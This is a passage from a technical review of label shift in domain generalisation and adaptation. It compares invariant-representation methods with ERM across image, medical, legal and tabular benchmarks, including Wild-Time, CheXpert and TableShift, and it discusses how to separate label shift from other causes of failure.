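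At a hospital with the opposite association, this rule would err 90% of the time. Someone who uses the attribute must therefore know the current proportions of all four combinations. The method, test-time label-shift adaptation (TTLSA), estimates them as follows:

1. Train a classifier to predict Y and S together, with an adjustment to the loss that treats all combinations as equally common. This discourages the network from using S as a shortcut to Y.
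2. Restore the original training proportions and calibrate the probabilities on held-out labelled data with bias-corrected temperature scaling.
3. Run the EM algorithm on unlabelled test inputs to estimate the new proportions of the combinations.
4. Correct the probabilities with these proportions, and add up the probabilities for each label over all values of S.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST and on CheXpert, which contains 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. On CheXpert, the label was pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and the attribute was sex. They trained with a strong association between label and attribute, then tested on 21 versions of the test data, in which the association ranged from equally strong to completely reversed.

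ERM became steadily worse as the association between label and attribute weakened and then reversed. The invariant methods performed about equally well on all versions of the test data. TTLSA did about as well as the invariant methods when label and attribute were unrelated, and better when they were associated in either direction. On Colored MNIST, its performance approached that of a model given the true proportions as the number of unlabelled test images rose from 64 to 512.

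These tests measured the area under the ROC curve, which depends only on how a model ranks the cases. With two classes, ordinary label weights multiply the odds of every case by the same factor, so they do not change the ranking. The improvement therefore came from information in the attribute that the invariant methods had discarded, rather than from a better threshold.

The table compares average test accuracy, in percent, on four further benchmarks. CelebA pairs hair colour with sex, and Waterbirds pairs bird type with background. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify how two sentences are logically related, and the attribute is the presence of negation words. CivilComments pairs toxic language with mentions of minority groups. "Balanced groups" means ERM on a subset with equal numbers of examples for each combination of label and attribute, which is a simple way to obtain a nearly invariant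 classifier.

| Dataset | Share of the largest combination, training → test | ERM | GroupDRO | Balanced groups | TTLSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 44% → 49% | 95.9 | 94.7 | 93.4 | 95.6 |
| Waterbirds | 73% → 39% | 93.2 | 93.1 | 93.5 | 95.2 |
| MultiNLI | 49% → 49% | 82.7 | 81.2 | 72.2 | 82.6 |
| CivilComments | 55% → 65% | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.6 | 85.0 |

TTLSA was 1.7 to 10.5 points more accurate than the classifier trained on balanced groups. But it was more accurate than ERM only on Waterbirds, the one dataset where the proportions changed greatly. Its large lead over the balanced classifier on MultiNLI cannot come from adapting to a shift, since the proportions hardly changed there. Balancing by discarding examples leaves less data for training and produces a classifier suited to proportions that do not occur in the test data.

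For accuracy on the worst combination, Sun and colleagues omitted the EM step and used the balanced probabilities directly. This version needs no test inputs, so it could be used in domain generalisation, but it loses the benefit of using the attribute's current association with the label. It reached 88.4% on Waterbirds and 84.7% on CelebA, compared with 88.0% and 87.4% for GroupDRO.

TTLSA also needs labels for the attribute during training, although a preliminary experiment gave good results with up to 90% of them missing. Its main assumption, that P(X|Y,S) stays fixed, fails if anything else changes how the inputs look, such as a new scanner whose type the attribute doesn't record. In some applications, rules on equal treatment may also forbid predictions that depend on a patient's sex, even if using it would make them more accurate.

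Jiang and Veitch (2022) introduced ACTIR (anti-causal transportable and invariant representation), which relaxes the requirement for attribute labels. According to Sun and colleagues, ACTIR makes the same assumption about the combined classes but does not observe S. It learns an invariant classifier by comparing several training domains, then adapts it using labelled examples from the test domain. Those labels make its setting easier than domain generalisation or the usual form of domain adaptation.

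Another alternative, generative multi-task learning by Makino and co-workers (2022), uses no test data. It assumes that the new proportions of the combinations can be obtained by raising the training proportions to a common power. A power of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a power of 0 makes all combinations equally common. Makino and co-workers leave the power open and report results for a range of values.

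### Classes that are missing from one domain

Label shift is most extreme when a class occurs in only one domain. In partial domain adaptation, some training classes are absent from the test domain, so their label weights are zero. In open-set adaptation, the test domain contains classes that were absent from training, so the standard estimators do not apply.

*Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (Ren, Guo and Yan, 2026) treats both cases with one method, ReOT. It applies optimal transport, which matches one set of points to another with the least total movement, to the features of training and test images. ReOT forbids moves between images with different labels, using predictions in place of the missing test labels, and it does not have to move every point. It uses the amount moved to or from an image to score whether the image belongs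 to a class that only one domain has.

The method excludes the suspected extra classes from the alignment and brings the images of each shared class closer together. For an additional loss, it reconstructs each training image's features from nearby test features and trains the classifier to recover the training label from them. It does all of this in a few small layers on top of a fixed ResNet-50 network.

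Ren and colleagues tested partial adaptation on four image benchmarks. Image-CLEF has 12 kinds of object from four sources. The table gives average accuracy in percent. "Classification loss only" is ReOT without its two adaptation losses.

| Method | Image-CLEF | Office-31 | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 83.7 | 86.5 | 61.7 | 51.0 |
| Classification loss only | 84.1 | 87.1 | 61.4 | not reported |
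| ReOT | 93.4 | 98.4 | 78.7 | 91.8 |

DANN did no better than the classification loss alone, while aligning the shared classes improved accuracy by 9 to 17 points. This agrees with the older results on reduced datasets. However, DANN probably did not match the features very closely. The Office-Home test domain has 25 of the 65 training classes. If the classes in each domain were equally common, a model that matched the features exactly and made no training errors could reach a test accuracy of at most about 38%.

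ReOT's gains over recent competitors were much smaller. The best alternative reached 93.1% on Image-CLEF, 78.3% on Office-Home and 91.7% on VisDA. On Office-31, a competitor reached 98.7%, slightly ahead of ReOT. The evidence for handling missing classes explicitly is therefore stronger than the evidence for ReOT's way of doing it.

Another check used one Office-Home task, from clip art to product photographs. ReOT reached about 82% with the 40 extra classes removed from training and 81.4% with them present. So on this task the extra classes barely reduced its performance, and it rarely mistook a shared class for an extra one.

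Open-set adaptation is harder because the extra classes have no labels. ReOT recognised 94.5% of the images from unknown classes on Office-31 but only 79.5% on Office-Home. Ren and colleagues use the harmonic mean of accuracy on shared classes and accuracy on unknown ones, so that a method can't score well by calling every image unknown, or none. On Image-CLEF, an older method, STA, had the highest accuracy on shared classes, 81.3%, but recognised only 55.1% of unknown images. Its harmonic mean was therefore 65.0%, compared with 84.4% for ReOT and 81.4% for the best competitor. On Office-Home, that competitor was ahead of ReOT by 0.4 points.

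## Observed performance on real data that changes over time

Class proportions often change over the years, so researchers can use dated records to test invariant features under naturally occurring label shift. They treat periods of time as domains, training a model on earlier periods and testing it on later ones. In these tests, invariant methods have rarely beaten ERM by a clear margin, and on some tasks they have done much worse. Label shift could explain these results, but so could other changes over the same years.

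### Training on the past and testing on the future

Testing a model on data from after its training period resembles practice, since every model in use works on such data. But the inputs, the appearance of each class and the label proportions all change together, so it is hard to tell which change caused a rise in errors. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of positives and gives false alarms on 30% of negatives. In a year with 50% positives, its error rate is 20%. If positives fall to 10% and nothing else changes, the error rate rises to 28%. It would rise by the same amount if positives stayed at 50% but false alarms rose from 30% to 46% of negatives.

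Error rates for each class would distinguish the two cases, but most benchmarks report a single score. Researchers could also resample the later data to match the class proportions of the training years and repeat the test. None of the comparisons of invariant methods below includes this resampling, although studies with other designs do separate the causes of a drop in performance.

### The Wild-Time benchmark

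*Wild-Time* has six tasks from five datasets. The years in the table are from the benchmark's appendix, and some differ from those in its main text. The last two columns show ERM's scores on held-out data from the training years and on data from the later years. Scores are accuracies in percent, except for mortality, where they are the area under the ROC curve multiplied by 100.

| Task | What the model predicts | Training years | Test years | ERM, training years | ERM, test years |
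|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | Gender, from a school portrait | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| FMoW-Time | One of 62 land uses, from a satellite image | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| HuffPost | One of 11 news categories, from a headline | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| arXiv | One of 172 subject categories, from a paper's title | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 |
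| Readmission | Return to hospital within 15 days, from diagnosis and treatment codes | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Mortality | Death in hospital, from the same codes | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 |

The drops average 11.5 points, but they are probably larger than usual because the researchers included only datasets with a clear drop. For each dataset, they also tried several dividing lines between training and test years and kept the one with the largest drop for ERM.

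*Wild-Time* also checks whether the later examples are simply harder. Training on data from all years raised accuracy on the later arXiv papers from 45.9% to 52.1%. However, the dataset sizes in the appendix imply that the later test sets include the training examples from the same years. Unless the researchers removed this overlap, the check overstates the benefit of newer data. On readmission, accuracy fell from 61.3% to 57.2% despite the possible overlap, which suggests that outdated training data did not cause the drop on that task.

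The researchers defined domains for CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO by sliding a window of L periods along the T training periods and treating each of the T − L + 1 window positions as a domain. They call the resulting methods CORAL-T, IRM-T and GroupDRO-T. HuffPost has four training years, so two-year windows give three domains.

Neighbouring windows share data, which makes their label proportions more alike. If positives make up 50%, 40%, 30% and 20% of four equally large years, the two-year windows have 45%, 35% and 25% positives, so the widest gap between domains shrinks from 30 percentage points to 20. For the hospital tasks, the appendix lists three or four windows of three periods each, but the training data have only two periods, so it is unclear what the domains were.

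The appendix plots the number of examples per class over time and notes that the label distribution changes in every dataset. It does not list the proportions or measure their effect. The researchers write that they found no good way to identify what causes sudden shifts.

### Results on the later years

The table gives average scores on the test years, with standard deviations over three runs in brackets. LISA trains on blends of two examples from the same class. Fine-tuning trains on the training periods in order, ending with the latest, while ERM trains on all of them mixed together.

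| Method | Yearbook | FMoW-Time | HuffPost | arXiv | Readmission | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.5 (6.2) | 54.1 (0.3) | 70.4 (1.2) | 45.9 (1.0) | 61.3 (3.5) | 72.9 (9.0) |
| CORAL-T | 77.5 (2.2) | 49.4 (0.4) | 70.1 (0.6) | 42.3 (0.6) | 57.3 (4.5) | 78.0 (2.6) |
| IRM-T | 80.5 (3.5) | 45.0 (1.2) | 70.2 (1.1) | 35.8 (0.9) | 56.5 (3.4) | 76.2 (6.3) |
| GroupDRO-T | 77.1 (1.7) | 43.9 (0.6) | 69.5 (0.5) | 39.1 (0.5) | 56.1 (4.4) | 76.9 (4.7) |
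| LISA | 83.7 (4.6) | 52.3 (0.4) | 70.0 (0.6) | 47.8 (0.5) | 56.9 (1.0) | 76.3 (8.9) |
| Fine-tuning | 82.0 (1.5) | 44.2 (0.6) | 69.6 (0.1) | 50.3 (0.4) | 62.2 (3.7) | 63.4 (1.9) |

CORAL-T and IRM-T did clearly worse than ERM on arXiv and FMoW-Time, the two tasks with the most classes. On readmission, ERM led CORAL-T by 4.0 points, but the spreads are large and there were only three runs, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The differences on Yearbook and HuffPost are also small compared with the spreads.

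Invariance may not be the main reason for the losses on arXiv and FMoW-Time. GroupDRO-T is not designed to learn invariant features, yet it trailed ERM by 6.9 and 10.2 points, respectively. All three windowed methods sample equally from every window, regardless of its size. FMoW-Time has 1,455 training images from 2002 and 21,404 from 2012, so equal sampling gives old images much more weight than they have in ERM.

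The theorems about matched features predict errors in the training domains, but CORAL-T fell behind ERM on arXiv mostly in the test years. It trailed by 0.5 points on held-out papers from the training years and by 3.6 points on papers from the test years. It may have suppressed words whose frequency was changing, such as the vocabulary of growing fields, which became more useful as those fields grew. Using windows that do not overlap hardly changed CORAL-T's accuracy on arXiv (42.1%) and raised IRM-T's to 38.9%, whereas accuracy should have fallen if label shift between windows were the main problem.

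LISA comes closest to label-conditional invariance because it combines only examples with the same label. On arXiv it beat ERM by 1.9 points, while mixup, a similar method that blends examples regardless of label, reached 45.1%. This fits the theory, but LISA did worse than ERM on FMoW-Time. The benchmark doesn't include a class-conditional version of CORAL or DANN, which would have tested the theory more directly.

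On arXiv, fine-tuning was 2.4 points less accurate than ERM on the training years and 4.4 points more accurate on the test years. About 39% of ERM's training papers date from 2007 to 2009, while fine-tuning ends with papers from 2016. The class proportions implicit in the fine-tuned model are therefore probably closer to those of the test years, but so is the vocabulary it learned. Unlike online estimators, none of these methods estimates the current class proportions from incoming titles.

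Later attempts to exploit trends have had mixed results. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, combined or extrapolated the parameters of past models on similar tasks, including ones involving paper categories and yearbook portraits. No method consistently beat using the latest model. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) reports better results. Its method, LoTiC, models change over time and ranked first in nine of ten settings on four real-world benchmarks. On Yearbook, it reduced error by 20.5% to 37.8% relative to the best competitor. The competitors included ERM and incremental fine-tuning, but not CORAL or IRM.

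### Accuracy and the area under the ROC curve

On hospital mortality, the order reverses, and CORAL-T scores 78.0 to ERM's 72.9. The researchers scored this task by the area under the ROC curve because deaths are much rarer than survivals. The area is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, counting ties as half. It does not depend on how common each class is, as long as the distribution of scores within each class stays the same.

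In the running example, a positive case outranks a negative one 64% of the time and ties with it 32% of the time. Ties count as half, so the area is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, whether 50% or 10% of cases are positive. By contrast, the accuracy of the rule "always negative" rises from 50% to 90%.

The reversal is a hint that label shift contributes to the losses on other tasks. A wrong threshold does not affect the area under the curve, so invariant methods would look better on mortality if their main problem on other tasks were the threshold. However, label shift also makes ERM's threshold outdated, so this explanation works only if the invariant methods have the worse threshold. The damage to features described in the proofs would lower the area too.

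The reversal may also be chance. ERM's standard deviation on mortality was 9.0, and its deficit of 5.1 points is about one standard error. The appendix gives the strength of CORAL-T's penalty on this task as 0.1 in one place and 1.0 in another, and with the lower value the method would be closer to ERM. The inputs are also ICD-9 codes, which American hospitals replaced with ICD-10 in October 2015, so the inputs may have changed abruptly during the test period.

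### Intensive-care records

A more precise test on the same hospital database did not reproduce the advantage of invariant methods. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, predicted four outcomes from the first four hours of an intensive-care stay and earlier records. They trained on 2008 to 2016, tested on 2017 to 2019, and treated each three-year period as a domain. They also reported how common each outcome was, in percent of patients:

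| Outcome | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days | 7.4 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Stay of more than 3 further days | 29.8 | 28.4 | 31.0 | 35.2 |
| Invasive ventilation | 10.2 | 10.1 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Sepsis | 12.7 | 10.2 | 10.8 | 10.6 |

Guo and colleagues trained 20 networks for each setting. They tested IRM, GroupDRO, CORAL, adversarial learning as in DANN, and a method that matches the distributions of predictions. They also tested versions of the last three that used unlabelled data from 100 to 1,500 patients in the test period. Some models were significantly better than ERM and others significantly worse, but no model's area under the ROC curve differed from ERM's by more than 0.050.

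These results are weak evidence about large label shifts, because the proportions changed so little. The share of deaths stayed within 0.3 points. This is another possible reason why invariant methods did not perform worse on mortality in *Wild-Time*, although that benchmark defines the outcome and selects patients differently. The largest change was in long stays. For a model with stable features, using the old probabilities for that outcome would increase the loss by at most 0.01 bits per patient. Guo and colleagues also used validation data to choose the strength of each penalty, and this tended to select values with little effect on training. Stronger penalties did not improve performance.

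Sepsis prediction had the largest drop in performance, and label shift can explain almost none of it. With an alarm threshold of 10% risk, a model trained on 2008 to 2010 detected 65% of sepsis cases in that period and correctly cleared 72% of other patients. In 2017 to 2019, the same model detected 57% and cleared 64%. Strict label shift would have left both rates unchanged. The change in prevalence alone would have raised accuracy from about 71.1% to 71.3%, but accuracy fell to about 63.3% because both rates dropped.

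BBSE, the standard correction for label shift, would have made things worse. The model would raise an alarm for about 38% of patients in the later period. BBSE would estimate from this and the old detection and false alarm rates that 28% of patients had sepsis, when the true share was 10.6%.

Newer data helped more than adversarial learning. In a scenario with 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, the old model misses 5 cases and gives 32 false alarms in the later period. ERM trained on all data up to 2016 misses 3 cases and gives 29 false alarms. Adversarial learning with 1,500 unlabelled patients also misses 3 cases and gives 28 false alarms.

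*EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* describes a similar failure in practice. A widely used sepsis model from Epic, developed on data from 2013 to 2015, gave many false alerts at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. The development data may also have come from different hospitals, so the change over time may not be the only cause.

### Neural architectures under temporal shift

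In *Drift Happens* (July 2026), Holzinger and Colletti studied network architectures using scores that depend less on class proportions. For each period in three datasets, they trained models on all data up to that period and tested them on every earlier and later period. The datasets were yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and arXiv papers in seven categories from 2000 to 2025. The study tested no invariant method, so it shows how much performance declines over time but not whether invariance would help.

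On the portraits, the largest convolutional network averaged about 93% accuracy in the last period it had trained on and 79.0% in later periods. A small network without built-in image structure fell only from 69.3% to 62.3%. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the models that fit the training period most closely degrade fastest. But a model close to chance has less accuracy to lose, and the convolutional network still had the highest average accuracy on future years of all 21 models.

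The two sexes are about equally common in the portraits throughout, so label shift cannot explain much of this decline. Distance in time does not fully explain it either, because after training on portraits up to 1978, the same convolutional network did better on later years (91.4%) than on 1978 itself (85.9%).

For the Amazon reviews, the models predicted the star rating from the text. Holzinger and Colletti computed the squared error separately for each rating and averaged the results with equal weight, so a change in the mix of ratings alone would leave a fixed model's score unchanged. Every model still did worse on future reviews, by 0.043 to 0.128, so reviews with the same rating must have changed in ways that made the models less accurate.

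On arXiv, Holzinger and Colletti averaged the ROC areas of the seven categories. Most models started between 95 and 98 and lost about 3 points. Label shift could still have contributed to this drop. For the machine learning category, the negatives include papers on computer vision and on quantum physics. If vision papers become more common among them, the negatives become harder to tell from machine learning papers, and the ROC area falls even if papers in each field look the same as before. Holzinger and Colletti state that the category mix shifts, but they do not report the proportions.

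### Legal texts

*ChronosLex* (Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair, 2024) tested the windowed methods on six legal tasks. In four of them, the model assigns topics to British or EU laws. In the other two, which are based on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, it predicts either which articles of the human rights convention the applicant claims a state has violated or which ones the court finds violated. A document can have several labels.

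They trained on all data before a cutoff and tested on the period just after it, repeating this as they moved the cutoff forward through the years. The table gives micro-F1, the F-measure pooled over all labels, as a percentage averaged over these tests. "In order" means fine-tuning on one period after another. LoRA does the same but keeps the original network fixed and trains only small added matrices.

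| Task | ERM | In order | CORAL | IRM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK laws, 18 topics | 83.9 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 83.5 | 86.2 |
| UK laws, 69 topics | 75.9 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 74.8 | 79.1 |
| EU laws, 21 topics | 78.2 | 78.0 | 75.7 | 76.7 | 78.9 |
| EU laws, 127 topics | 66.2 | 65.9 | 60.6 | 62.8 | 67.2 |
| Court cases, articles violated | 69.3 | 68.3 | 72.2 | 76.3 | 70.4 |
| Court cases, violations alleged | 74.9 | 74.3 | 70.3 | 73.4 | 75.1 |

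CORAL and IRM trailed ERM on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, articles violated, IRM led ERM by 7.0 points, although Santosh and colleagues write that the invariant methods underperformed throughout. But when every article counted equally, IRM scored 48.7% and ERM 51.4%. IRM therefore probably did better than ERM on common articles and worse on rare ones, so its ranking depends on how much weight the score gives to each label.

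Researchers disagree about how much label shift matters in these texts. According to Santosh and colleagues, *Improved Multi-label Classification under Temporal Concept Drift* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2022) attributed the decline over time mainly to changes in the label distribution. Santosh and colleagues reply that the language changes too. They split the training documents into an older and a more recent half and measured how far the vocabulary for each label differed from that in the test documents. Across the six tasks, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence ranged from 0.31 to 0.41 for the older half and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the recent half.

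Some labels have few documents, which inflates these figures, but the recent half was still closer to the test documents on every task. Models trained on the recent half also did better. On EU laws with 21 topics, for example, they reached a micro-F1 of 76.2%, compared with 72.2% for models trained on the older half. The recent half's label proportions may also have been closer to those of the test documents, but Santosh and colleagues do not report this. Their measurements are good evidence that conditional shift occurs in legal texts, but do not show whether it does more harm than label shift.

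## Studies that separate label shift from other causes of failure

Label shift is only one possible reason why invariant methods rarely beat ERM by much. The methods may achieve invariance among the training domains but not in the new one, or achieving it may make the features worse. The relationship between inputs and label may change because the inputs leave out something important. There may also be too few training domains to identify which features are stable. The evidence for these other explanations includes failures that label shift cannot have caused.

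### Comparisons with ERM since 2020

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) reported that carefully tuned ERM matched the specialised methods for domain generalisation on seven image datasets. According to *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021), two of these datasets consist of MNIST digits, four combine unrelated collections with similar labels, and only TerraIncognita, a set of camera-trap photographs, is realistic. TerraIncognita also has a serious label shift between its domains, so poor results on it could have several causes.

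Later comparisons found broadly similar results. The benchmark *Wilds* (2020) has ten datasets chosen to resemble practical problems, and existing methods did not close the performance gap between familiar and new data. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested 19 methods on 15 prediction tasks. The methods included DANN, CORAL and IRM, which were tested on tasks with several training domains. No method consistently beat the ordinary baselines. Some newer methods have done better on images. RC-ALIGN, for example, averaged about four points more than ERM on four standard benchmarks.

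*Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) explains the result of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz by citing a lower bound on error from Wang and co-workers (2024). The bound assumes unlimited data from each training domain, and Wang and co-workers attribute the error to having too few domains. This explanation does not require label shift, because three hospitals, for example, may be too few to distinguish a stable sign of disease from one that happens to work at all three.

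### Splitting the test error into four parts

Galstyan and colleagues developed a way to locate a model's failure. It requires labelled data from the new domain, so it is a tool for diagnosis, not training. They measure four error rates:

- A is the model's error in the training domains.
- B is the lowest error in the test domain that any final classifier could reach on the model's features.
- C is the test error of the single classifier that works best on training and test domains together.
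- D is the model's actual test error.

The test error is then the sum A + (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C). In order, the four terms measure the error due to underfitting, inseparable test features, misalignment between training and test features, and a wrong final classifier.

This split is hard to interpret when the label proportions differ, as the running example shows. The table gives the four parts for the best rule based on the radiologist's sign.

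| Part of the error | Trained at 50% positives, tested at 10% | Trained at 10%, tested at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Underfitting | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Inseparable test features | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Misalignment | 0.10 | 0 |
| Wrong classifier | 0 | 0.30 |
| Test error | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The sign has the same distribution within each class in both domains, so it is perfectly aligned given the label. The first column still shows a misalignment of 0.10 and negative inseparability because the best decision threshold changes.

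Galstyan and colleagues assume that label proportions are the same in all domains, and they chose two datasets that fit this assumption. One is a version of Colored MNIST in which every domain gives each digit its own random colour. In the version used to test IRM, by contrast, colour predicts the label in training. The other dataset is Camelyon17, which has 450,000 small images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals. The task is to detect tumour tissue, and *Wilds* includes equal numbers of images with and without it. Any failure on these two datasets must have a cause other than label shift.

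On Colored MNIST, most methods failed, usually with an error above 80% on the unseen domain used for the analysis. Their features were invariant across the training domains, but a simple classifier could use them to distinguish the unseen domain from the training domains. Underfitting and inseparability were close to zero, so the features separated the digits within each domain. The errors came from misalignment and a wrong final classifier.

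The exception was ERM+HSIC, which penalises any statistical dependence between features and domain. With a suitable penalty strength, it made the features invariant in the unseen domain too, and the test error fell to 9%, the same as in training. A stronger penalty made the features collapse. Matching P(Z) can therefore work well when the label proportions are equal, provided that the features are also invariant in the new domain.

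On Camelyon17, the invariance learned in training carried over to the unseen hospital but didn't reduce the error there. How easily a classifier could tell the domains apart did not correlate with that error. For the better models, the largest part of the error was inseparability, meaning no linear classifier on their features would have done well at the unseen hospital. As training continued, the features became more invariant but less reliable for the unseen hospitals, even with ERM, which has no invariance penalty.

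Galstyan and colleagues then trained only a final classifier on top of a fixed network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The error at the test hospital was 7.7% with ERM and 8.1% with IRM, compared with 28.7% when they trained a whole network with ERM. They take this as a reason to work on the classifier without changing rich features. However, the fixed network also had a different architecture and was trained on far more images, so the experiment doesn't show that avoiding invariance caused the improvement. They acknowledge that the causal link between invariance and poor features is unclear.

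Galstyan and colleagues explain in an appendix why they left label shift out. It can occur between training domains, between individual training and test domains, and between the training domains as a group and the test domains as a group. The wildlife photographs in *Wilds* have all three kinds, because the mix of species differs from camera to camera. If the test domain has more examples of easy classes, label shift can raise overall accuracy and hide a decline on each class. They add that most algorithms for domain generalisation ignore the problem, and that they knew of no study of robustness to unknown label shifts, even with P(X|Y) fixed.

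### Changes in P(Y|X) in tabular data

Results on tabular data suggest more strongly that label shift matters. Across the TableShift tasks, accuracy in the training domains and the size of the change in label proportions together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on new domains. Two methods designed to be robust to changes in label proportions did not remove the link between label shift and lost accuracy.

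Neither result establishes the cause. There are only 15 tasks, each with a single value for the change in label proportions. A change in economic conditions, for instance, could alter both the share of people with high incomes and what a given job pays, so the label shift might be a result of another change. The failure of the robust methods is not evidence against label shift as the cause, because they had no data from the test domain and could not estimate its label proportions.

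Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, tried to separate the causes by measuring how much of each drop in accuracy comes from a change in P(Y|X). They compared 22 algorithms on five datasets about US residents and road traffic, with states, cities or years as domains. The algorithms did not include IRM, DANN or CORAL. In 169 pairs of domains, accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87.2% of these pairs, a change in P(Y|X) accounted for over half of the drop, and in 70.2% it accounted for over 60%. (The introduction to the paper gives 80% for the pairs in which this change was the main cause.)

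Their method, taken from Cai and co-workers, compares errors on a "shared distribution" that gives most weight to inputs common in both domains. If a model's error on these inputs rises when P(Y|X) changes from the old domain's to the new domain's, the method attributes that rise to a shift in P(Y|X). It attributes the rest of the increase in error to a shift in P(X).

This leaves no separate category for label shift, which changes P(Y|X) by definition. Suppose a classifier trained on data with 10% positives always predicts "negative" and is then used where 50% of cases are positive. Its error rises from 10% to 50%. On the shared inputs, its error is 13% under the old P(Y|Z) and 42% under the new one. About 72% of the total increase therefore counts as a P(Y|X) shift, although only the label proportions changed. The finding that P(Y|X) shifts predominate is thus compatible with label shift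 playing a large role.

In one example from Liu and colleagues, a model that predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 was about 81% accurate in California, where 41% of the people in the data earn that much. Its accuracy was about 10 points lower in Puerto Rico, where only 11% do. They attribute 89% of the drop to a shift in P(Y|X).

Strict label shift can hardly explain the whole drop in accuracy. If P(X|Y) were fixed, the model would misclassify the same share of high earners in both places, and likewise for low earners. Accuracy could then fall by nearly 10 points only if the model recognised practically every high earner in California and made all its mistakes on low earners. A model trained where high earners are the minority is unlikely to do that.

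When Liu and colleagues added each person's English proficiency to the data, the drop in Puerto Rico shrank from about 10 points to about 2, although the share of high earners there was still 11%. This suggests that most of the drop came from a missing input, even though label proportions had also changed greatly. The same input did not help a California model applied to South Dakota, where the share of high earners is 27%.

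### Temporal shift in health insurance claims

In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) looked for changes over time in the records of over 1.6 million patients, mostly from Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They predicted 242 outcomes, such as a new diagnosis, an abnormal laboratory result or a procedure within the next three months. The comparisons use data from 2015 to 2020, or 2017 to 2020 for diagnoses. Each outcome in each year after the first is one task, which gives 1,010 tasks.

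For each task, the study trained one model on data from the previous year and another on data from the current year, then tested both on the current year. It counted a shift if the newer model's area under the ROC curve was significantly higher, and by more than 0.01. Most benchmarks, including *Wild-Time*, instead compare one model's performance in two periods, so a change in how hard the cases are can be mistaken for the effect of outdated training data.

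The results depended heavily on the choice of test. Ji and colleagues found shifts in 98 tasks (9.7%), 62 of them in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. The usual comparison flagged 72 tasks, but only 37 of these were among the 98. When the researchers searched for groups of patients on whom the old model did worse, they found at least one in 93.0% of tasks.

They then attribute individual cases to label shift, domain shift or conditional shift, but do not report in the main text how many of the 98 tasks belong to each kind. Their test would also miss strict label shift, because it does not affect how well a model ranks patients.

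The cases Ji and colleagues call label shift must therefore involve more than a change in how often the outcome occurs. For example, the share of patients who had a colonoscopy fell from 1.2% to 0.8% in 2020, and the 2019 model ranked patients less well than the 2020 model. The kind of patient who had the procedure had probably changed too. In another case, laboratories switched between two formulas for estimating kidney function in 2018, and the records listed the results under different codes. A model trained on one code was marked wrong when a low result appeared under the other. Ji and colleagues merged the codes into a single outcome, whose frequency was stable, and the old and new models then performed equally well.

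The cases of conditional shift include enough figures to estimate the effect of label shift alone. In one case, the share of patients who received an inpatient consultation fell from 0.52% to 0.35% in 2019. Under label shift alone, the odds of a consultation would have fallen by the same factor in every group of patients. The share among patients with heart failure would then have dropped from 7.5% to about 5.2%, but it dropped to 1.8%. Ji and colleagues link this to Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, which had stopped paying for such consultations.

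Nursing care shows a similar pattern. Its overall frequency rose from 0.35% to 0.89% in 2016. Among patients recently discharged from a nursing facility, it rose from 16% to 55%. Label shift alone would have raised it to about 33%. In both cases, the overall change in frequency explains less than half of the change in the group most affected.

### Hidden confounding

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) propose hidden confounders as a common cause of all these changes. A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor that influences both the inputs and the label. For example, a state's economic policy affects both household incomes and who receives food stamps. If such a factor changes between domains, P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can all change at once, so neither label-conditional nor predictive invariance has to hold for the recorded inputs.

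According to their main theorem, a model should learn the relationships specific to each domain under such confounding, instead of looking only for invariant ones. One step of the proof wrongly assumes that, when the label causes the inputs, the label gives at least as much information about the domain once the features are known as it does on its own. In an equal mix of the running example's two domains, the label gives 0.147 bits of information about the domain on its own, but only 0.102 bits once the sign is known. The hidden factor in that example affects only the label, but if it also slightly affected the sign, it would be a confounder and the numbers would barely change.

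Reddy and colleagues estimated the four changes on eight real datasets from TableShift and found all of them significantly different from zero. They infer that hidden confounding is present, but two unrelated changes, one in how common the label is and one in how the inputs are recorded, could produce the same result. The estimates are also unreliable, because for seven of the eight datasets the estimated change in P(Y|X) is larger than is possible for a binary label.

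They also compared methods, averaging over five random choices of settings. An ordinary neural network trained with ERM was 83.6% accurate in familiar domains and 73.3% in new ones, while IRM reached 71.2% and 64.9%. IRM was further behind ERM in the familiar domains than in the new ones, which suggests that it mainly underfit, perhaps because of the random settings. Neither hidden confounding nor label shift is needed to explain this result.

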